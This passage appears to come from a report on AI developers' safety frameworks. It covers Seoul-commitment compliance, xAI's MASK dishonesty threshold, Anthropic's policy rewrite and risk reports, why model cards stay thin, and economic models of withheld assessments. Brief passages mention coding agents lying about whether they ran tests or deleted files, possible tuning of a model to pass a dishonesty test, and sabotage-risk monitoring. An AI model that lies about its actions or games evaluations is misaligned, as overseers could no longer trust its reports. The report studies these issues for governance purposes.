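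That makes 12 of the 20 signatories (60%), but the figure depends heavily on what qualifies as a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks the 12 policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, protection against model theft, and conditions for halting deployment or development. The table applies looser and stricter definitions to these results.

| What counts as a framework | Of the first 16 signatories | Of all 20 |
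|---|---|---|
| METR's list plus the IBM and Samsung documents | 12 | 14 |
| METR's list | 10 | 12 |
| Listed policies with capability thresholds and a condition for halting development or deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Listed policies with all nine elements | 6 | 6 |

The third row is closest to the Seoul text, in which companies promised to set thresholds and to plan for what they would do if they could not stay below them. By that definition, fewer than half of the 20 companies had kept the promise by December 2025. The third row excludes Cohere, Naver and Nvidia because METR found no capability thresholds in their policies.

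When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly met every part of the promise. The ten included Meta and xAI, although METR counts both as having published a policy. The Midas Project gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

The companies that missed the deadline still had no framework months later. METR listed the same six in December 2025 as in March, whereas the late system cards of 2025 arrived within weeks. GovAI still counted 12 companies with frameworks in early 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no published framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. The latest information on the other four is from December 2025. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore still that 12 of 20 companies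 have frameworks by METR's definition.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

METR's March 2025 count included a draft from xAI. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the draft was mostly placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, six months after the deadline.

In the August version of its safety framework, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of dishonesty. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

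xAI's defence was that the limit did not apply, because it had designed the model for coding. A coding model may indeed face few of the situations that MASK tests. But Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. An agent that lies about whether it ran a test or deleted a file could cause a lot of damage. If xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could also have written that into the policy it had finished a week earlier.

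xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but presumably means the rate of dishonesty.) The limit may have given xAI a reason to make the model more honest, or the company may have tuned the model to pass this particular test. A single score can't distinguish between the two.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that xAI has no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, so the thresholds are not binding in practice. This is consistent with xAI's own wording, quoted by METR, which introduces the thresholds and procedures as ones the company "may utilize".

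Outsiders could spot the breach only because xAI had set a numerical threshold and published the score. Thresholds defined in words leave more room for argument, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 illustrates. OpenAI classed the model as its first with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under the company's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

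OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the launch. Even on OpenAI's reading, the rule is weak, because the company can't reliably tell when a model meets the condition.

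### What Anthropic's policy promised

Anthropic built its original Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then commitments. If a model became capable of, for example, helping people make biological weapons, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI reads this as an implied promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready in time.

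The promise always included an exception. In the 2023 version, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

By its own account, Anthropic mostly kept to the policy. In 2024 it reported a few small lapses, including finishing a set of evaluations three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy led it to develop these safeguards.

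That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees would be capable of stealing a model and that the larger danger came from many users getting around the filters. The reasoning may be sound, but outsiders have grounds for suspicion because Anthropic eased the standard in the month it had to meet it.

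### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The table summarises the main changes that GovAI identified.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate | No such promise |
| Theft of models by states | A commitment to stronger security at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
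| Automated AI research | A formal case that risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | No such threshold, only a higher one |
| Future safeguards | Specified for two levels ahead | Specified for one level ahead |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's if they were more effective and no more expensive. It also introduced the risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

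Anthropic changed its research threshold at an awkward time. On 10 February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, though a crossing was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold. Anthropic had published a Sabotage Risk Report on the model, but it no longer had to produce the formal case that the old policy would have required once a model crossed the threshold.

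Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low. But longer laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The American government had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that no company could put some of the stronger safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research institute, describes its highest level of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

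Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thought the old policy created pressure to deny that models had dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, although it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast".

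GovAI's analysts at first disliked the change, which dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, but they later came to accept most of it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would not keep. They still think that dropping the promise makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or a requirement that the board approve certain models.

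This criticism is hard to answer. Competition is a reason not to promise a unilateral pause, but a minimum safety budget would hardly let competitors overtake Anthropic. Anthropic also dropped the commitment in anticipation of a situation that it acknowledges "has not yet arisen", in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company, in two situations, to delaying a model that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic writes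 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### Whether the risk reports have appeared on time

Anthropic has met its schedule so far. It published its first risk report with version 3.0 of its safety framework on 24 February 2026, and the second was due within six months. The second report, which runs to 186 pages, came out on 14 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). That was ten days before the deadline. The next is due by mid-February 2027.

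The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication. This is the longest gap the policy allows, under a rule Anthropic had added only on 8 July. The report did cover an unreleased model more capable than any the company had described before.

Anthropic published its first report on time and rated the risk of its models automating research with catastrophic results as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR published the review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

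Anthropic itself then corrected another part of the February report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in filtering on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In August the company raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". This shows that a complete and punctual report can miss a serious problem. It is also good evidence for requiring periodic reports that look back at earlier ones, because a one-off system card might never have been corrected.

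METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw much more non-public data. Anthropic could redact that data from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research.

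AI meets that threshold if it doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have without it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report, which put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", with METR's calculation of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Both statements can be true, but a reader of the public report would not have guessed how close the company was to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it.

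On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic has promised to publish more, but the filing does not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration.

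The original policy would have required stronger safeguards or a pause at a threshold like this. Under the current one, Anthropic plans to keep detailed logs of its AI development, look for signs of sabotage in them and report what it finds. Crossing the threshold can also require Anthropic to get an outside review of a risk report. It is unclear whether that requirement applies yet, since Anthropic has not said that any particular model has crossed it. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December, with version 3.4 still in force.

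Outside scrutiny is increasing. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. This goes well beyond what the policy requires, although Anthropic could presumably withdraw the access as freely as it granted it.

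### The AI Safety Index and other companies' revisions

Other companies besides Anthropic have revised their frameworks. OpenAI replaced its "beta" framework with a second version in 2025. Google DeepMind added manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company to the risks it covers, and Meta now explains in more detail how it identifies threats. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 Index credits these companies and xAI with fuller frameworks, and notes that legal deadlines in the US and EU were approaching.

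It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. In its earlier framework, for example, Meta had promised to stop development if a model reached the critical level and the company could not reduce the risk. METR's 2025 count of companies with conditions for halting development is therefore probably too high for late 2026.

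GovAI's separate analysis supports this finding for Anthropic. The case against the others is less clear, because the Index's main recommendations urge Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse the change, but not OpenAI or Meta. For OpenAI, the reviewers were more concerned that its leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group.

The Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded each area, each deciding how to weight the indicators, and the Institute averaged their grades.

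| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

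Small differences in score can change a grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. The grades for safety frameworks also don't measure whether a company has published one. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- without a framework, largely because the reviewers took Chinese regulation into account. All nine companies did worst or joint worst on existential safety, their plans for preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe. (The Institute's text gives the top grade in this area as C-, but its table has nothing above D+.)

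The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, and it let companies supply evidence that was not public. But companies that answer surveys probably also publish more in general, as with those that wrote their own reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". A panel less worried about extinction might have given higher grades, and outsiders can't check the individual reviewers' grades because the Institute keeps them confidential. The factual findings are more trustworthy than the grades, since anyone can compare the old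 and new versions of a company's policy.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own. Businesses that download a Mistral model can adapt it and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine it. The company called it a risk to let a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

The objection is partly valid for indicators such as protection against fine-tuning (further training that could remove a model's safeguards). A developer can restrict fine-tuning much more easily on a model it hosts itself. But Mistral's reply does not explain why it has no framework. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for downloadable models, and Meta published a framework while its flagship model was free to download.

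## Why do staff leave documentation unfinished?

A company's leaders decide whether it will have a safety framework, but engineers usually write its model cards and dataset cards, because they know the model and the data best. Researchers have interviewed many of these engineers and watched a few at work. Most of the interviews concern Western companies and everyday machine learning, so they are better evidence of why model cards are thin than of why a frontier developer's system card is late.

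Suppose an insurance company is building a model to rank claims by urgency. The product manager wants a model card with the usual nine sections and asks the engineer training the model to write it.

### No credit for the work

Engineers have little reason to start documentation early, or at all. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 people who work with machine learning at one large technology company, twice each, in the summer of 2020. Between interviews, they asked participants to answer the 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* about a dataset they had used recently. One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

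Only one of the 11 datasheets that Heger and colleagues analysed was detailed throughout. Its author spent one or two hours answering the datasheet questions, out of five or six in total, and the rest noting where the company already kept each piece of information. Participants got every question at once in a 15-page Word document, whereas Gebru and colleagues recommend adapting the list to the project, so this wasn't a fair trial of datasheets. But it closely resembles what happens when a busy person receives a long form that nobody requires.

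Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, heard similar complaints from a wider range of organisations. They interviewed 24 practitioners in 11 countries, half at AI platform companies and the rest at large technology companies and consultancies. Some engineers said documentation did not affect their performance evaluations or promotions. Everyone in the sample already worked on documentation in some way, so the average engineer is probably even less interested in it.

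Staff leave documentation unfinished partly because the person who writes a card rarely needs it. The insurance engineer already knows what the model does, so the card will mostly save time for somebody else. One team in Heger and colleagues' study began recording where its data came from only after missing records had left the team itself unable to use a helpful dataset.

Some employers now reward staff for documentation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, documentation was usually informal and depended on individual enthusiasm. Later studies describe designated staff and standard procedures, and in some companies good documentation counts towards a person's performance targets. The review cites only two studies for such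 targets, so it is hard to say how common they are.

### Answers spread over several teams

When the insurance engineer does open the template, the section on training is easy to fill in, but the section on data is harder because another team collected the claims and a third labelled them.

Heger and colleagues found that people who worked with finished datasets often didn't know how the data was collected, while those who ran the raw data feeds struggled with questions about labelling. Participants commonly left such questions blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one person asked a colleague to confirm an answer, and others didn't know whether finding out was their job. A field can therefore be blank because nobody asked a colleague who knew the answer.

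*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) describes a team building a model to sort citizens' proposals by theme on a government consultation platform. A complete card would have needed facts from the state-owned IT company that hosted the data, the data team that extracted it from an anonymised copy of the live database, and the separate team of political scientists and lawyers that moderated the content. The AI work was also outside the project's agreed deliverables, so a missing card would not have shown up as a missed obligation.

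The problem is common beyond this one project. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) places documentation among the main difficulties when teams build a product together. Bhat and colleagues report that the study drew on 45 practitioners from 28 organisations. They add that missing documentation leaves later teams with hidden assumptions about a model and no record of the key decisions.

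*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of how product managers make ethical decisions about generative AI, found that they tended to assume someone else was taking care of responsible use. This was especially so if senior leaders did not stress that every team shared the responsibility. In the insurance company, the product manager could chase the answers but may assume that the engineer is handling the card, while the engineer is waiting for the manager to find out who labelled the claims.

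### No clear reader and a badly fitting form

The engineer now has to decide how much to explain, which depends on who will read the card. A claims handler needs to know when to overrule the ranking, while another engineer needs to know how to retrain the model.

Several people told Chang and Custis that they didn't know how much detail to include because they didn't know who their audience was. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study mostly wrote for themselves and didn't define terms that outsiders wouldn't understand. They also doubted that anyone would read the documentation, which can make finishing it seem pointless. One said that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then book a meeting to ask questions.

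The form may not suit the system. *Datasheets for Datasets* assumes a fixed collection of data. Heger and colleagues asked participants to choose a dataset of that kind, but ten of the 14 chose one that grew continuously. One participant, when asked over what period the company had collected the data, could only answer that it had started when the company was founded. The insurer's engineer would have the same difficulty because claims arrive every day.

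Staff have the most trouble with questions about harm. Nine of Chang and Custis's 24 interviewees used public templates such as model cards, and several found it particularly hard to predict how others might misuse a model. In Heger and colleagues' study, five people answered no when asked whether there were tasks their dataset should not be used for. Another objected to "speculating" at all about how a dataset might affect people. Most participants needed prompting before they connected the questions with responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns.

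Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that staff leave documentation unfinished partly because the model card template treats ethics vaguely and puts it near the end. Clearer instructions might not be enough, though. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and interviewing staff at one organisation in 2023. Its governance team had supplied templates, step-by-step instructions and training, but a data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part on data sources, which helped with the task at hand. A developer said she would use the risk templates only if the organisation made her.

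The data scientist skipped the same kinds of sections that are missing from public model cards. She wasn't writing for the public, so the pattern can be explained without fear of bad publicity or lawsuits.

### Details forgotten by launch

The insurance engineer doesn't have to finish the card, so they put it off until the week of the launch. By then the team has trained many versions of the model and no longer remembers why it dropped one group of claims from the data.

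Engineers can later recover some facts from a model's files, such as its size, but the history of the team's decisions is much harder to reconstruct. Winecoff and Bogen found that people in a hurry sometimes copy text from the documentation of a different system. Staff turnover makes past decisions even harder to reconstruct. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees had to update the documentation for a model that had changed many times within a few months, after the person responsible had left the company.

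Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed an organisation where one team filled in its templates after development, solely to show clients that it had complied. A card produced this way may look complete, but it can't have influenced any development decisions.

Test results are the hardest information to recover because the tests may never have been run. If nobody checked whether the insurer's model gives a lower rank to claims written in poor English, the engineer has no result to look up, and testing properly would take more than a week. Staff may also be unable to use suitable tests. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), practitioners reported that they could not use some publicly available tests that they thought would be useful. One obstacle was an agreement not to share customers' data outside the company. Other practitioners lacked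 support from their organisation or were actively discouraged.

### No authority to delay the release

An engineer who asks for two more weeks to run a missing test will probably be refused. Deng and colleagues report that staff working on responsible AI often have to fit into schedules set by product teams, and that leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Winecoff and Bogen add that people who record an ethical problem may have little say over the product's goals or deadlines. So even without legal worries, it is easier for the engineer to leave the section out of the documentation than to write "not tested", which gains them nothing and may lead to awkward questions.

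Some organisations in Chang and Custis's study dealt with this by tying the document to something the team already wanted. They required it before the pre-launch review, listed it as a project deliverable, or made it a task in the team's work plan. An engineer whose team had put it in the work plan said that finishing the task was a reward in itself.

Under these rules, an engineer who can't launch without a card has a reason to start early and to chase other teams, and a manager has a reason to allow time for it. But the rules only ensure that the team submits something. Deng and colleagues found many practitioners who feared that their procedures were turning into box-ticking. Unless the reviewer can send back a card with an empty evaluation section, the insurer may get a full set of cards with the same gaps.

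### Whether staff shortages are the cause

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. In many of these studies, practitioners described severely understaffed teams, with engineers assigned to the product first. Many practitioners also had so little time that they could test a system only superficially. Newer studies report some improvement as companies create dedicated roles, but the staffing gap remains large.

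The problem is worse at start-ups. The chief technology officer of one told Chang and Custis that hiring a risk manager would be impossible to justify because the board would rather have another data scientist. A participant at another start-up called documentation a "luxury".

The testimony in these 161 studies is weaker evidence of cause than the number of studies suggests. They include Heger and colleagues' study, described above, so they are not independent of the earlier evidence. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included a controlled experiment. Only nine had participants from Asia. People may also prefer blaming a lack of time to admitting that they thought the work unimportant.

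The time needed to write a card is a poor explanation on its own. In Heger and colleagues' study, answering the questions for the one thorough datasheet took at most two hours, and the Hugging Face employee who wrote cards for 42 models needed about 40 minutes for each. Even a small company can usually spare that much time. Collecting facts from other teams and running tests takes far longer, so staff shortages probably hinder documentation more before anyone starts writing.

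When a company cuts its safety team or shortens its testing period and then publishes a thinner report, the loss of staff or time may be the reason, but a change in priorities or pressure from a competitor's launch could have caused both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar teams, some of which lost staff or time and some of which did not, and count the tests and finished sections each produced. The interview studies can't do this because they mostly record what people say about their own workplace at one time.

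Nahar, Yang and colleagues found better causal evidence that motivation matters in a controlled study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no particular interest in responsible AI. Some read ordinary examples of how an AI system might cause harm, while others read AI-written stories designed to be surprising, severe and relevant to their own work. In one story, maintenance software kept postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because the lift was rarely used, until the one disabled employee who relied on it was trapped for hours.

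Practitioners who read the surprising stories spent ten times as long identifying possible harms and found five times as many new categories of harm. They had no extra staff or authority, so lack of interest must explain some of the thin answers people normally give. But they weren't working under a real launch deadline. The insurance engineer might list more harms after reading such a story and still have no time to test for them.

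The lab study of DocML, Bhat and colleagues' prompting tool, has the same limitation, but the tool fits what practitioners ask for. Many participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted documentation built into the software they already used. Winecoff and Bogen cite evidence that people make more errors and note fewer ethical concerns when they have to write in a separate tool.

### What AI can and can't fill in

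Practitioners have long wanted software to write the documents for them, and language models can now do much of this writing. The most useful test so far is *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), which describes two tools. The first rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template. It did this well, losing a median of 4.5% of the original card's facts and misplacing material in only 1.9% of sections.

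The second tool generates a new card from a model's files and any research paper about it. Toma and colleagues tried it on 48 Hugging Face models that already had good cards, so they could compare the two. Of the generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct. The others had a median of one inaccurate section, usually because the text was speculative or cited a source that did not support it. The generated text was close in meaning to the originals overall, but less so in sections that require interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

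This tool would save a company some work, but someone who knows the model, likely the same busy engineer, would still need to check every card, because 22 of the 48 contained a mistake and nothing on the page would show where it was.

The success rate would probably also be lower for typical models. Toma and colleagues started with 944,178 models, narrowed them to the 1,000 most popular, and kept only those with cards of at least 1,000 words (about five times the 2022 average), among other conditions. The tool's most important source was the model's research paper, which an undocumented model is less likely to have. But the tool ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which newer models have long since surpassed, so repeating the test today should produce fewer errors.

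Other projects address the same problem, including *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model cards and dataset cards. But accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether AI has eased the shortage of labour inside companies. Finding out would take a trial that compares teams drafting with and without AI, counting the hours they spend and the sections they finish. There is reason for caution, because software helped cards multiply on Hugging Face while most of their risk sections stayed empty.

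At the insurance company, an AI tool could describe the model's design, training data and licence from its files. It couldn't report how often the model misjudges claims in poor English if nobody had tested that. It also couldn't say which manager had accepted the risk, or explain why the team treated expensive claims as urgent unless someone had written the reason down. Winecoff and Bogen similarly consider the reasons for design decisions hard to document automatically and often crucial for judging harm.

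An AI agent with access to the model might run the missing test itself. That could help more than drafting does, because testing is the slower part of the job. The company would still have to provide suitable data and computing time, choose which groups of customers to compare, and decide how large a difference is acceptable. If the result were bad, somebody would also need the authority to postpone the launch.

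A tool that fills every section, even when it lacks the information, could make matters worse, because a fluent paragraph about possible bias looks like the result of an investigation, while an empty section shows readers that information is missing. In the tool that rearranges existing cards, Toma and colleagues instructed the language model to write "Not available" wherever the original had no information. The same rule would also make sense for new cards.

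Software may be most useful after the launch, when the engineer has moved to another project. Mamirov and colleagues note that documentation often stays the same while the model changes. A program can update version numbers and test scores, but a person has to update the sections that need judgement. Winecoff and Bogen warn that the information most important for managing risk could therefore become the most out of date. Readers would have little reason to suspect this if the card showed a recent date.

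## Why would a company hold back an assessment it has finished?

A company with a finished assessment has already done the tests and the writing, so a lack of staff or time can't explain why it holds the assessment back. Google said it had run extra safety tests on its updated Deep Think mode but did not publish them, and Meta released only a summary of its human rights assessment in India. Economists have studied choices like these since the early 1980s, usually in terms of a seller who knows a product's quality and a buyer who doesn't. They first argued that the seller should almost never gain by withholding that information.

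### Why silence should look like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100, and only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller can stay silent or be vague, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples" on the label, the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument the same year.

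Suppose that AI companies' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Every company has an accurate assessment, publishing is free, and the audience pays each company according to the quality it expects. If nobody published, the audience would expect 50 from everyone, so every company above 50 would gain by publishing. The audience would then expect only 25 from the rest, so the companies between 25 and 50 would publish too. The expected quality of a company that hasn't published keeps halving until only a company at zero has no reason to publish.

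AI companies don't behave like this, so some of the assumptions must be wrong. One such assumption is that the audience can verify what a company publishes. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer specialist in the world. Many safety assessments are closer to the boast, because outsiders can't repeat the tests. A careful developer then has trouble distinguishing itself from a careless one that publishes an equally confident report.

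The audience must also reward safety. In the Hugging Face experiment, new model cards had at most a weak effect on downloads, which suggests that this reward may be small. But even if both assumptions held, two other problems would keep some companies from publishing.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model adds a cost of publishing, such as the expense of verifying a report or the harm from giving information to competitors. Stanford's Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for a company that does equally well either way. If its quality is T and publishing costs c, then:

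T − c = average quality of all companies below T

The left side is what the company gets by publishing, and the right side is what it gets by staying silent. Since quality ranges evenly from zero, the average below T is T/2. If publishing costs 10:

T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20

A company with a quality of 15 would get 5 by publishing (15 minus the cost of 10), but it gets 10 by staying silent, because that is the average quality of the silent companies. Every company below 20 stays silent for the same reason. Doubling the cost to 20 raises the threshold to 40, and at a cost of 50 no company publishes.

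The model assumes that publishing costs every company the same amount, and Smith notes that this assumption is often criticized. For AI, the cost probably depends on what the report contains. A report that reveals a serious flaw is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than one that finds nothing, so the companies with the worst results may have even more reason to withhold them.

### How unfinished assessments give cover to withheld ones

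Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when publishing it would not hurt the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so the audience can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news.

Suppose that a share p of companies have no assessment, and that their average quality is 50 like everyone else's. Companies that do have one withhold it if their quality is below T. The silent companies are then a mixture of the two groups, and the company at the threshold must be worth exactly the average of that mixture:

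T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

If half of companies have no assessment, this simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, which gives a threshold of about 41. If a tenth have none, it becomes 9T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the threshold falls to about 24. The table also includes the case where some companies have no assessment and there is a publishing cost of 10. Its last two columns are shares of all companies, including those without an assessment.

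| Companies with no assessment | Cost of publishing | Others stay silent below | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| None | 10 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 0 | 24 | 68% | 22% |
| 50% | 0 | 41 | 29% | 21% |
| 10% | 10 | 35 | 58% | 32% |
| 50% | 10 | 52 | 24% | 26% |

Unfinished assessments therefore make it easier for companies to withhold finished ones. When half of companies have nothing to publish, the audience thinks fairly well of a silent company, so one with a score of 40 can benefit from staying silent. The same company does better to publish when nearly everyone has an assessment, because the audience is then more suspicious of silence.

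Getting more companies to finish their assessments therefore increases publication in two ways, because there are more assessments to publish and companies publish a larger share of them. In the free-publishing case, cutting the share of companies without an assessment from 50% to 10% raises the share that publish from 29% to 68%. That share would reach only 53% if companies kept publishing finished assessments at the old rate. The number of withheld assessments hardly changes, because companies withhold a smaller share of a larger total.

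A company also loses this cover if the audience learns that it has an assessment. Once Google told the Midas Project that it had tested Deep Think, it could no longer claim to have nothing to publish. Under this theory, a sceptical reader should have taken the missing results as a bad sign, or at least as a sign that Google saw some disadvantage in publishing them.

### Audiences that trust silence too much

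Readers may not be that sceptical. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory with a game in which one player has private information and chooses whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence. The informed players' beliefs about how others would react were accurate on average, and strongly predicted how much they withheld.

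Suppose that, in the worked example, every company has an assessment and publishing is free, but half of the audience naively expects 50 from any silent company. The other half correctly expects T/2. A silent company then gets the average of the two, so T = (50 + T/2)/2, or about 33. The naive half of the audience alone would therefore lead about a third of companies to withhold their assessments.

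Jin and colleagues found that players trusted too much in this way when they did not get repeated feedback. Such feedback is rare in AI, because people seldom find out what a withheld assessment contained. But a laboratory game represents ordinary customers better than it represents regulators or large business customers, who can ask a company why it has published nothing.

Even an expert may be unable to tell why a company says nothing about AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. They found that 32% of the 100 largest acknowledged none, and they estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%. Some companies that acknowledged none may be managing risks they prefer not to discuss, for example to protect a competitive advantage, while others may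 never have looked for any.

Companies are also selective about which risks they mention. Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged dangerous capabilities, which experts considered one of the most severe risks. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not publicly listed at the time, so it shows little about how they behave.

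### Lawsuits and broken promises

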